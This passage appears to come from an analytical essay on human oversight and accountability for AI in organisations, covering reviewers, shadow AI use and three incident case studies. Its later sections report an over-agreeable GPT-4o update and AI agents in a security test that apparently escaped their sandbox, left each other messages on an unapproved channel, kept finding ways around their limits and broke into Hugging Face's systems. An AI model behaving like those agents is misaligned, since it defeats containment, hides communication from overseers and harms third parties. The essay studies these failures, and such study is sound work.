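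The first three are also the conditions under which someone is morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues can define an effective overseer as a morally responsible person who wants to do the job properly. This makes Elish's complaint more precise. If a reviewer couldn't have stopped an error, or had no way to know about it, she wasn't responsible for it, even if her job description assigned her that responsibility. People seem to feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a choice.

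Consider the temporary worker who approves 4,000 letters a week with a few colleagues.

| Condition | What she has | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can reject a letter | She can't change the prompt or slow the flow |
| Knowledge | She can recognise a rude or garbled letter | She has no time to open the rent account, and nobody has told her which errors are common |
| Self-control | She starts the day alert | After three hours of nearly identical letters, her mind wanders |
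| Fitting intentions | She would like the letters to be right | Her manager counts approvals and wants a written reason for each rejection |

She partly meets each condition, which is probably typical of office reviewers, though we would have to look at real offices to know how typical. Sterz and colleagues expect the duty to explain oneself, in the last row, to make overseers more attentive. But if the duty applies only to rejections, an overseer may approve a letter she suspects is wrong to avoid explaining a rejection. The association would do better to ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including approvals.

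Managers choose almost everything in the right-hand column. Answering the critics this way therefore means conceding a good deal to them, because human oversight can work, but whether it does depends largely on people other than the overseer. Sterz and colleagues also allow for shared responsibility, so a manager who knew about the faulty letters and could have stopped them remains responsible even if the reviewer is too.

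### Automated checks

If reviewers are so unreliable, the association could let software do the routine checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the result. Software can check a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs either expensive human oversight or someone trustworthy to do it. The framework also recommends stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

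A program can verify part of a rent letter. It can compare the amount in every letter with the rent account, and repetition doesn't make it less accurate. In the earlier invented example, 200 of the 4,000 weekly letters were faulty, and hurried reviewers caught 40 per cent of them, so 120 went out. Suppose that 140 of the 200 contain an amount that doesn't match the account, and that the program stops them all. That leaves 60 faulty letters, and if the reviewers still catch 40 per cent of them, 36 go out. The reviewers may read less carefully once they know that the program is there, but even if they caught nothing, 60 faulty letters would go out, half as many as before.

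The objection is that someone must still answer for the checks. Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. If the chatbot and the program both read last month's balance, they will agree on the wrong amount, and every letter will pass. A second AI model could check the tone of the letters, but it may overlook the same faults as the first. If another check is added to test these checks, someone must answer for that one too. The program also can't explain to the board why it compares amounts but not addresses, so by Bovens's definition it can't be accountable.

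However, being accountable for an automated check is much more manageable than reading 4,000 letters. Someone has to decide what the program compares, make sure it uses an independent and current record, and test every morning whether it stops a letter with a wrong amount. None of this requires hours of unbroken attention. The reviewers can then spend their time on complaints, disputes and other work that needs judgement.

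### Who has to answer before deployment

People who hold this view agree with those who want a named owner that the important decisions come before deployment, but they disagree about what must be settled by then. A named owner could approve the letter tool on her first day and promise that staff will read every draft. Green would ask her for evidence that reading the drafts works, and want someone outside her department to judge it. He would also hold the vendor accountable for what it built, and the organisation's leaders for choosing to use it, before holding the reviewer accountable.

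Moving accountability up to the institution brings back the problem of many hands. A board of twelve can approve a justification that none of its members has read closely. The two views therefore depend on each other to some extent, and an institution should have both Green's written case and a named owner who will defend it. The reviewer would still answer for her own conduct. She would have to explain herself if the association gave her six minutes a letter, access to the rent account and the authority to stop the run, and she approved the letters unread.

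## How personal chatbot use becomes organisational use

Green wants organisations to justify an algorithm in advance. They can do this, or name an owner before the first trial, only if someone in charge knows that a trial is about to begin. If staff start using a chatbot on their own, a team may already depend on it by the time a manager hears of it.

### From one good letter to a team's routine

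The housing association's use of the chatbot for letters went through four steps: a private success, repeated use, sharing with colleagues, and dependence. The fifth step comes after the incorrect letter, when the association finds out about the chatbot and has to buy it or ban it.

*Shadow AI is the new shadow IT* (Caldwell, 2026), an article in a magazine published by the HR software company Deel, includes interviews with several people who describe parts of this path at their companies. Ryan Michaels, a biotech researcher, had no AI tool from work, so he subscribed to Claude himself and finished in moments what used to take most of a morning. His manager noticed the change in his output within two months but never asked about it. When the subject later came up by chance, Michaels was open about it.

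Colleagues influence whether people use AI at work. In a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees by the research and advisory company Gartner (2025), 37 per cent said they don't use AI, although they could, because their co-workers don't. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but if these employees are right, each person who starts using AI makes it easier for a colleague to start.

Dependence can then grow without anyone planning it. Firdaus Syazwani, founder of Dollar Bureau, told Caldwell that his staff and contractors were already using ChatGPT for research, drafting and summaries when he began setting rules. Some had become noticeably faster, and he warns that apparent differences in performance may reflect differences in tools and training. A housing officer who writes her letters without a chatbot will look slow next to a colleague who uses one, which gives her a reason to start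 even if nobody tells her to. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on a study by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that employees who get used to personal AI tools become less tolerant of the rigid ones their employer provides.

The association's first practical opportunity to discover the officer's chatbot use came at the second step, when she started finishing letters faster than usual. If she used a work computer, a log of websites would have shown her first visit to the chatbot, but not that she was writing to a tenant in arrears. If she used her own phone, there would be no log. Her colleague noticed how fast she was working and asked how she did it. Her manager could have asked the same question that week, when only one person was using the chatbot. She might not have answered honestly, for the reasons Mollick gives, but Michaels's case suggests that some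 employees hide nothing and are never asked.

### How common it is

Estimates of how many people use personal AI accounts for work range from under half to nearly nine in ten, mostly because researchers count different things. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Netskope, which sells security software, examined the accounts people used in the organisations it monitors. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examined company devices, pooling data from almost a hundred contributors. Project NANDA interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Two more security companies measured activity instead of people. Harmonic Security counted minutes, according to TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now*, and Akamai counted interactions.

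| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Employees whose employer gives them an AI tool (survey, early 2026) | 88% also use personal AI tools for work |
| Netskope | AI users in monitored organisations (to October 2025) | 47% use personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier |
| Verizon | AI users on company devices (2025 data) | 67% use non-company accounts, down from 72% |
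| Lichtenberg, on Project NANDA | Companies (2025) | In over 90%, staff regularly use personal AI tools for work |
| TechRadar, on Harmonic | Minutes on personal and free accounts | 64.5% are for work |
| Akamai | Interactions with AI at companies | Nearly half go through personal accounts |

The gap between Gartner's and Netskope's findings is much wider than the factor of two it appears to be when both are measured on the same basis. Netskope found that 62 per cent of AI users have an account managed by their organisation and that 9 per cent use both a managed and a personal account. About 15 per cent of people with a managed account (9 out of 62) therefore also use a personal one, compared with 88 per cent in Gartner's survey. This is probably because Gartner asked people, who can include the chatbot on their own phone, while Netskope detects only what passes through the systems it monitors.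 Netskope's customers may also be atypical, since they have paid for software to control this behaviour. The true figure for an ordinary employer could be anywhere between the two.

A smaller survey of 574 employees in Australia (Gartner, 2026) supports Gartner's larger one. Among those whose employers expect them to use AI, 86 per cent also used personal tools, but this group was only 38 per cent of the sample, or about 218 people.

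The Project NANDA figure of over 90 per cent is the least useful for estimating how many workers are involved, because it includes a company whether one employee uses a personal chatbot or all of them do. Suppose each employee has a 5 per cent chance of using one, independently of the others. In a company of 50 people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. The study also found that only 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions. In at least half of the companies, then, staff used personal tools and the company hadn't bought a subscription. Private use doesn't always lead to a purchase, but it can lead to deployment, as it did at the housing association.

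None of these studies measures shadow AI exactly, because a personal account can be approved and an employee can also break the rules on a company account. A survey by the software company PagerDuty, which Caldwell cites, comes closer. It covered 1,250 professionals at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and 66 per cent had used an AI tool at work while believing they weren't allowed to.

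#### A falling share of a growing number

Netskope reports that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent in a year, which it presents as encouraging. It also reports that the number of people using AI in the average organisation tripled over the same year. At those rates, an organisation that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them using personal accounts, would now have 300, with 141 using personal accounts, nearly twice as many as before.

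Verizon's figures follow the same pattern, with 45 per cent of employees now using AI on company devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. If the 72 and 67 per cent in the table apply to these regular users, the share of all employees who use AI through non-company accounts rose from about 11 per cent to about 30 per cent.

Neither company followed the same people over time. The new managed accounts may belong to employees who gave up their personal ones or to colleagues who had never used AI before, so the figures can't measure how often personal use became organisational use.

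#### What the vendors make of their numbers

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the problem, which gives them a reason to choose alarming explanations even if their counts are accurate. Netskope reports that detected violations of data policy doubled in the year that prompts rose sixfold, to a monthly average of 223 per organisation. It concludes that many leaks go undetected, since half of organisations have no enforceable data protection rules for these tools. The same figures mean that detected violations per prompt fell by two thirds. Undetected leaks could explain that fall, but so could people becoming more careful or using AI for less sensitive tasks.

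Netskope also notes that the share of users who switch between personal and managed accounts rose from 4 to 9 per cent, and takes this as a sign that company tools still lack the convenience or features people want. But many more people now have managed accounts, and the share of them who switch did not increase. It went from 16 per cent (4 out of 25) to 15 per cent.

Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) wrongly states at the top that the use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45 per cent. In the full report, that figure counts regular users of AI on company devices, with or without approval. A manager who read only the release could conclude that nearly half of her staff are breaking the rules.

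### Why a good private result may not last

The officer who reports that the chatbot writes excellent letters may be right about her own letters, but the association may still get bad ones when everyone uses it. One reason is that she chose which letters to give it. In the invented example of 4,000 letters a week, 200 had faults, and 150 of those were among the 400 letters about repayment plans. If the officer had learned to write repayment letters herself, she would have seen faults in 50 of the other 3,600 letters, or 1.4 per cent. If the association then made the same chatbot the default for every letter, the rate would be 5 per cent, because the chatbot would also be writing the repayment letters.

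*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from the observation that an AI system can be excellent at one task and confidently wrong at another that looks almost the same. He compares the range of possible tasks to a river and the system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The system's answers are reliable close to a pylon, but it has to guess between pylons, and its guesses are worst in the middle of a long span.

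Suppose the bridge has a short span of 2 metres and a long one of 8. An engineer who averages the two spans gets 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 20 per cent of the distance on the short span and 80 per cent on the long one, so the average span under her feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

An engineer who judges a bridge by the average gap between its pylons can call it safe when it isn't, because people crossing it spend more of their time over the wide gaps. In Gans's basic model, where the pylons stand at random intervals, the average gap that users experience is twice the average gap between pylons. An organisation makes the same mistake if it tests an AI system on one example of each kind of task, because the difficult kinds may come up more often in its staff's work than in the test. For systems in a certain range of quality, the organisation will see good test results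 and adopt the system, even though its staff would do better without it.

A skilled private user tends to use a chatbot only for the tasks that suit it, so she gets real value from a system that isn't worth using for everything. The people in the Project NANDA study seem to choose their tasks in this way. Seventy per cent preferred AI for drafting emails, but 90 per cent preferred humans for work they considered critical. A manager who hears about one officer's success and tells the whole team to use the chatbot for all letters is adopting the tool without the officer's selection of tasks.

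The model contains no data. Gans's warning about tests applies only when the test underweights difficult tasks. A silent trial on live letters avoids this problem because it includes easy and difficult letters in the same proportions as normal work.

#### Who gains and who pays

A private user also gains more from AI than her employer does, because it spares her the effort. Suppose, using invented figures, that errors in AI-drafted letters cost the association £1 more per letter than the time saved is worth. The association would prefer the officer to write the letters herself, but she finds this tedious and would pay £2 to avoid each one. Even if she minds the association's loss as much as her own, she comes out £1 ahead on each letter, so she uses the chatbot.

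Gans calculates the size of this disagreement. Let *R* be the average error at which the organisation would break even, divided by the AI system's actual average error. If a perfect answer is worth 1, the organisation gains an average of 1 − 1/*R* per task, so it wants staff to use the system only if *R* is at least 1. A worker who saves effort worth *c* by using the system will do so whenever *R* is at least 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 0.25, she will use any system with *R* of at least 0.8, but her employer loses on average when *R* is between 0.8 and 1.

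Gans assumes that the worker takes her employer's losses fully into account. Real employees usually don't, since the association pays the compensation and another team may answer the complaint, so the range in which they use AI too much is probably wider than his formula suggests. The officer's relief from tedious work is arguably a real benefit that the association is wrong to ignore. But the officer doesn't count the harm to a tenant who gets a false demand for money, and the association counts it only to the extent that the mistake costs the association something.

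#### What else changes

The officer knew the tenant, had her case in mind and read the draft before sending it. A new colleague who inherits the prompt may know none of the tenants, and with a higher caseload she has less time to read each draft. The letters also go to people whose cases the officer would never have chosen for a first try with the chatbot, such as a tenant who doesn't read English well and won't notice if the amount is wrong.

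The association may also buy a different product from the one that impressed her. Ariana Rodriguez told Caldwell that her employer's Copilot is "perfectly capable", but that her personal AI works better for her because it can draw on years of conversations. Her employer can't buy that history, and TechRadar points out that if she leaves the company, it stays in her personal account, along with any company information it contains.

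Even the same product changes from version to version. Aditya Gaur, who works on client websites, told Caldwell that his company's tool made more things up with each upgrade and once broke all the code on an important client's site. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason to be careful with results from last year's version.

### What carries over

Private trials still teach people things that an organisation needs to know, such as which letters the chatbot drafts well, which facts it tends to get wrong and how to word the prompt. Gans treats this knowledge as part of *mastery*, which means learning where a system is reliable and how to rephrase a task so that it falls within that area. In his model, people learn this quickly when their work is narrow and follows stable templates, and slowly when it is varied. Rent reminders are narrow work of this kind, but an officer who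 also uses the chatbot for legal questions and disputes about damp will need far more practice before she knows when to trust it.

However, people in the model learn only from answers they check. An officer who has sent 300 letters without checking any against the rent accounts knows that the chatbot is fast and that few tenants have complained, but she knows little about how often the amounts are wrong. A manager who wants to learn from her should ask how many letters she compared with the accounts and what she found. The manager can learn more from 40 checked letters, three of them with wrong amounts, than from 300 that seemed fine.

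Knowledge of failures also gets out of date. People who avoid a task because an old version did it badly won't discover that the new version does it well, so they don't benefit from the improvement. Gans calls this an abstention trap. For this part of his argument, he assumes that new versions are never worse at anything, which is the opposite of Gaur's experience. A team that inherits the officer's list of safe and unsafe letters should therefore retest both kinds after an upgrade.

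Habits of checking or not checking also carry over. The officer may have opened the rent account before every letter without thinking of it as part of her method, so when her colleague copies the prompt, he gets the wording but not the habit. New staff then learn from him that drafting a letter means pasting in the facts and pressing send. The association could prevent some of this by storing each prompt with its check, such as "compare the amount with the account before you read the draft".

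A team is likely to drop its checks when they are most valuable. In Gans's model, a check is worth making if it costs less than the losses it avoids, and it avoids the most losses when the system is almost good enough to use without checking. People can refuse to use a terrible system, and an excellent one makes few errors to catch. But a run of good letters from an almost good enough system also convinces people that they can stop checking. Gans assumes that a check always reveals whether the answer is reliable, so his model overstates the value of a check by a tired reviewer who reads quickly.

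### When the tool connects itself to company data

A chatbot can leak only what someone types or uploads, but employees have begun to bring in AI tools with much wider access. At Parallel Learning, a company with more than 300 employees, security software found over 40 outside AI services connected to company accounts. Some were transcription and note-taking tools that requested access to calendars and meetings. Meryll Dindin, the head of technology, told Caldwell that the real danger came from connections that could reach company data with permissions nobody had thought through, rather than from people using AI.

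Browser extensions create a similar problem. Verizon found that in the average company, more than 15 per cent of users had installed AI extensions without authorisation. Many of these collect what the user is looking at, including internal company pages, to give the AI system context.

These tools mostly read and record, so not all of them are AI agents. But an agent needs the same kind of permission, and employees are evidently willing to grant it. If a housing officer connects a personal assistant to her work email to summarise messages from tenants, she approves the connection once, in a few seconds, and the assistant can then read every message that arrives. Her colleagues don't see her do it, and her manager won't notice her writing letters any faster. A list of the services with access to company accounts is therefore much more useful for finding connected tools than watching how people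 work.

### Ban, tolerate, supply or register

#### Bans

Caldwell's interviews describe two bans that failed. A client of Christian Espinosa, who runs the security company Blue Goat Cyber, banned ChatGPT across its engineering organisation and monitored compliance. About six weeks later, Espinosa's team traced AI-generated design documents to three engineers who had been copying the text from a personal Gmail tab. Chris Kirksey, who runs a marketing agency for healthcare companies, reviewed a regional healthcare organisation that had banned outside AI writing tools. Everyone on the team found a way around the ban within a week. The approved replacement crashed regularly and required three extra approval steps for each piece of writing.

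Monitoring can miss workarounds. Rafay Baloch, a security tester, found a company whose system caught files staff uploaded to AI tools but missed text they pasted into the browser. Most monitoring also does not track people once they switch to a phone or a personal hotspot.

Consultants are a biased source on whether bans work, since a company whose ban works has less reason to call them. Netskope, which sells products that block AI tools, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that 90 per cent of organisations block some AI apps. It considers these blocks very effective because the number of apps it tracks grew fivefold in a year, to more than 1,600, while the average organisation went from using six to using eight. This is weak evidence, because people wouldn't need five times as many chatbots even if nothing were blocked, and Netskope can't count the apps they use on their phones.

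Both sides could still be right, because they mean different things by a ban. Officers lose little by complying if the association blocks one chatbot with poor security and offers another, but they have a strong reason to use chatbots on their phones if it bans all of them and leaves caseloads at 110 tenants. How the association writes its rules also matters. Caldwell cites a study of 433 office workers in which clearer security policies reduced people's intention to work around them, while an overload of policies increased it. The study measured intentions, which don't always match what people do.

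#### Toleration

Michaels's manager tolerated his use of AI by not asking about it. This does no harm at first and lets people find out what the tools are good for, but the manager can't learn from a practice he hasn't discussed, or stop one that goes wrong. According to IBM's 2025 figures, again in Caldwell, the average data breach cost $670,000 more at organisations with heavy shadow AI use than at those with little or none. Organisations with heavy use may also be lax about security in other ways, so unapproved AI may not account for the whole difference.

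Toleration can also end abruptly. Kirksey reviewed the case of a project coordinator at a firm of about 200 people who drafted client documents with a personal ChatGPT account for nearly four months. She had a backlog, and the company's platform was slow. When the firm found out, IT locked her account within 24 hours, and lawyers had drafted a disclosure to clients by the third day. HR heard about it on the sixth day, when the clients did. Kirksey objects that nobody talked to the coordinator about why she had done it before the firm settled its legal position. Colleagues who saw this would presumably be less willing to mention their own chatbots.

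#### An approved tool

In Netskope's data, the share of AI users with managed accounts grew from 25 to 62 per cent, which suggests that many people will use an official tool if they have one. Dindin blocked a few services at Parallel Learning but concentrated on supplying better ones, including Claude, Gemini and an internal tool for data too sensitive for a consumer account. His monitoring showed scattered use moving to the supported tools as they improved. It was sensible to rely on monitoring rather than a survey, although his, like anyone else's, may miss use on phones.

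Gartner's 88 per cent shows that providing an official tool often isn't enough to stop people using their own. People gave Caldwell different reasons for this. Loc Dang, a marketing specialist, gives up on tools that are slow, heavily filtered or bad with long prompts. Gaur would accept a slower tool if it made things up less often. Harmonic blames awkward logins. It also found that legal and governance staff spend 81 per cent of their AI time on approved tools, while operations staff spend only 18 per cent. Lawyers may be more cautious, or the company may have bought tools that suit them. An average for the whole organisation would hide the teams that do most of their AI work on unapproved tools, where nobody can see it.

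Training may matter as much as the choice of product. According to Gartner, 73 per cent of the most productive AI users are managers or executives, while the employees who do most of the work that AI could automate often get too little support. Gartner also found that people who combine personal and company tools are 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who use only company tools. Enthusiasts are probably more likely both to use several tools and to report good results, so personal tools may not explain the whole difference. But employees who believe a personal tool saves them time won't stop using it just because their employer tells them to.

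An organisation can also approve the use of a personal account. Gaur uses his own Gemini and Claude subscriptions. His manager has agreed to this, HR has approved a form, and IT does routine checks. His employer set this up within weeks of an earlier incident and has kept it in place for 18 months. The employer at least knows that he uses AI and what for, but has less control over the data than it would with a company account.

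#### An amnesty with a register

The association could also promise not to discipline anyone for AI use they report by a certain date, and enter each report in a register. Gartner recommends a central repository of AI uses so that staff can share lessons and avoid duplicating work, but it offers no evidence on how well one works and doesn't propose an amnesty. The case for combining a register with an amnesty is mainly practical, because staff have little reason to report a tool if they expect to be treated as the coordinator was.

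Syazwani suggests that such a register should focus on which workflows now depend on AI and what risks that has created, rather than on who uses it. For each use, the association could record the task, the account, the kind of data people type in, the checks they make, the mistakes they have found and the colleagues who have copied the prompt. The last item matters because it shows whether a private trial has already become a team's routine. Each entry also needs a review date, because a register that nobody updates will soon become inaccurate as the team's work changes.

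In an amnesty, the association can promise not to punish an officer who typed a tenant's debts into a consumer chatbot, but it can't promise to keep the incident confidential, because it may have to tell the tenant or a regulator. It should explain this before anyone reports anything. If officers learn it only after they have come forward, few will respond to the next amnesty.

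## What happened when trials ran without clear accountability

An employer can't investigate a private trial it never hears of, so the best-documented failures come from companies that knew they were testing something. Three have records detailed enough to compare. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The same questions apply to each: who was reviewing, what they could see, whether they could stop the trial, who learned of the problem and when, and who bore the consequences.

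### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, which reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

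The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to use emergency braking merely to soften a crash. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

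Vasquez could therefore have stopped the car, and she had a clear view of the road. But she had no say in how Uber ran the trial. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

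#### What Uber could see

Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Since Uber checked so seldom, many more operators were probably doing the same. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

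The company also knew about the hazard that killed Herzberg. It trained operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road away from any crossing, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real pedestrians doing this. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet its developers had written software that couldn't account for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

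Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, so it gave a safety manager's duties to the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management. The appointment met neither of Thompson's conditions for an overseer, because the head of operations lacked the knowledge for the job and wasn't independent of the test programme.

Arizona's government asked for even less. It had no process for approving tests. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies to send the state a written statement about safety and legal compliance only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's car had a person in it, so Uber didn't send one. A statement probably wouldn't have saved Herzberg, because the state had no process for verifying what companies wrote. Still, Arizona treated the presence of a person as a substitute for scrutiny, which is what Green objects to in policies on government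 algorithms.

#### Who paid for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages, so the courts had to deal with responsibility separately.

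The county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but didn't explain why in her short letter. She returned the file so that other prosecutors could consider charges against Vasquez, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019).

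Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. More than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyer argued that an accident was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. But Uber also required her to log unusual events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

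Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on a different phone. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its data contradicted this. Her case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger directly and was breaking a rule Uber had taught her.

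Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it limited them to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people in every car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. Uber also set up a safety department that didn't answer to the developers, and let any employee request a halt to testing. Several of these changes required no new discovery, since Uber had been using two people per car only months before the crash and already had cameras.

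Less changed outside Uber. The NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no process for approving tests 20 months after the crash. It also recommended that the federal road safety regulator require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars, and evaluate each report. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

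On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

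OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves well. Some of these testers said the update "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

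The good results were also less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The live trial also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings. People tend to like a model that has learned to please them, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. A program that checks a rent letter against the same outdated balance the chatbot used has a similar weakness.

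#### Advising and blocking

OpenAI decided to release an update with good results even though a few testers felt uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks its biggest mistake was trusting the figures over the testers. OpenAI's account uses "we" for whoever made the decision, so an outsider can't tell whether it was one person or a committee.

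The testers could advise the people in charge, who could decide that other evidence mattered more. A reviewer with the power to block can stop a release until someone has dealt with her concern. OpenAI already had reviews that could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help to cause harm, and did not cover faults in the model's personality.

A reviewer who only advises needs someone who will listen to her and a record of what she said. A reviewer who can block a release also needs protection from colleagues who want it to go ahead, and some idea of when to block it. A tester who can only say that a model feels odd might hesitate to block its release when every chart looks good, even if the rules allow her to.

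Giving every tester a veto would also block some good updates. In an invented example, a company prepares 20 updates, two of which are harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about both of these and six of the 18 good ones. A veto would stop both harmful updates, but six of the eight blocks would be unnecessary. That may be worthwhile if a block means a week's delay and a harmful release reaches hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the testers' instincts are.

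A weaker power might be enough. Any tester could delay a release until a named person has investigated the concern and replied in writing. If a reviewer in the housing association's pilot thought the letters sounded cold, the head of housing could still approve them, but she would have to read some first and explain her decision, and she couldn't later claim that nobody had warned her.

OpenAI promised more than this. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with reliability, deception or personality as reasons to block one, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the figures look good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce small updates in future. The post doesn't specify who gives the approval, which an outsider would need to know to hold anyone to account.

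### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They apparently did this because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them solve the test. This chronology comes mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

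| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training are using a shared internal service as an unapproved message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a security test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
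| 5 July | After the shared service fails, responders discover that it has been compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' likely role. It tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
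| 21 July | OpenAI (2026) discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. On 17 July, before it knew this, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

#### People who could have stopped it

The staff who responded in June knew more than Vasquez's supervisors had learned about her, and apparently had more power than the GPT-4o testers. They had seen unusual activity, traced it to a particular test, and found that agents were using the message board. Stopping the test was evidently an option, since the on-call staff advised against it. Responders also took the shared service offline a week later.

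A team inside OpenAI had noticed some of this behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. But by early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication might mean, because nobody had put the observations from May and June together for them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

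OpenAI interrupted the agents' access on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests two days later. Within a day, agents had found another way to leave each other messages, and they were soon using a different flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. The repairs closed particular routes, but agents kept looking for ways around their limits. OpenAI had also trained some of the agents while the earlier message board was running, so they may have learned to use one.

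The decision to restart therefore mattered at least as much as the decision to stop. Before approving the restart, an owner could have asked for a short safety case, like those hospitals write, explaining why the agents had behaved as they did and what would prevent it from happening again. Whoever wrote it would have had to explain the message board. The safety case might still have been wrong, but the leaders would have known what they were accepting.

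OpenAI has since become much slower to restart work. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. It now decides separately whether to resume each kind of work, with network restrictions and requirements for monitoring and review. Even lower-risk security tests didn't resume automatically. Its wider plan covers containment, monitoring, model training and more centralised incident response.

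#### Safeguards that someone had switched off

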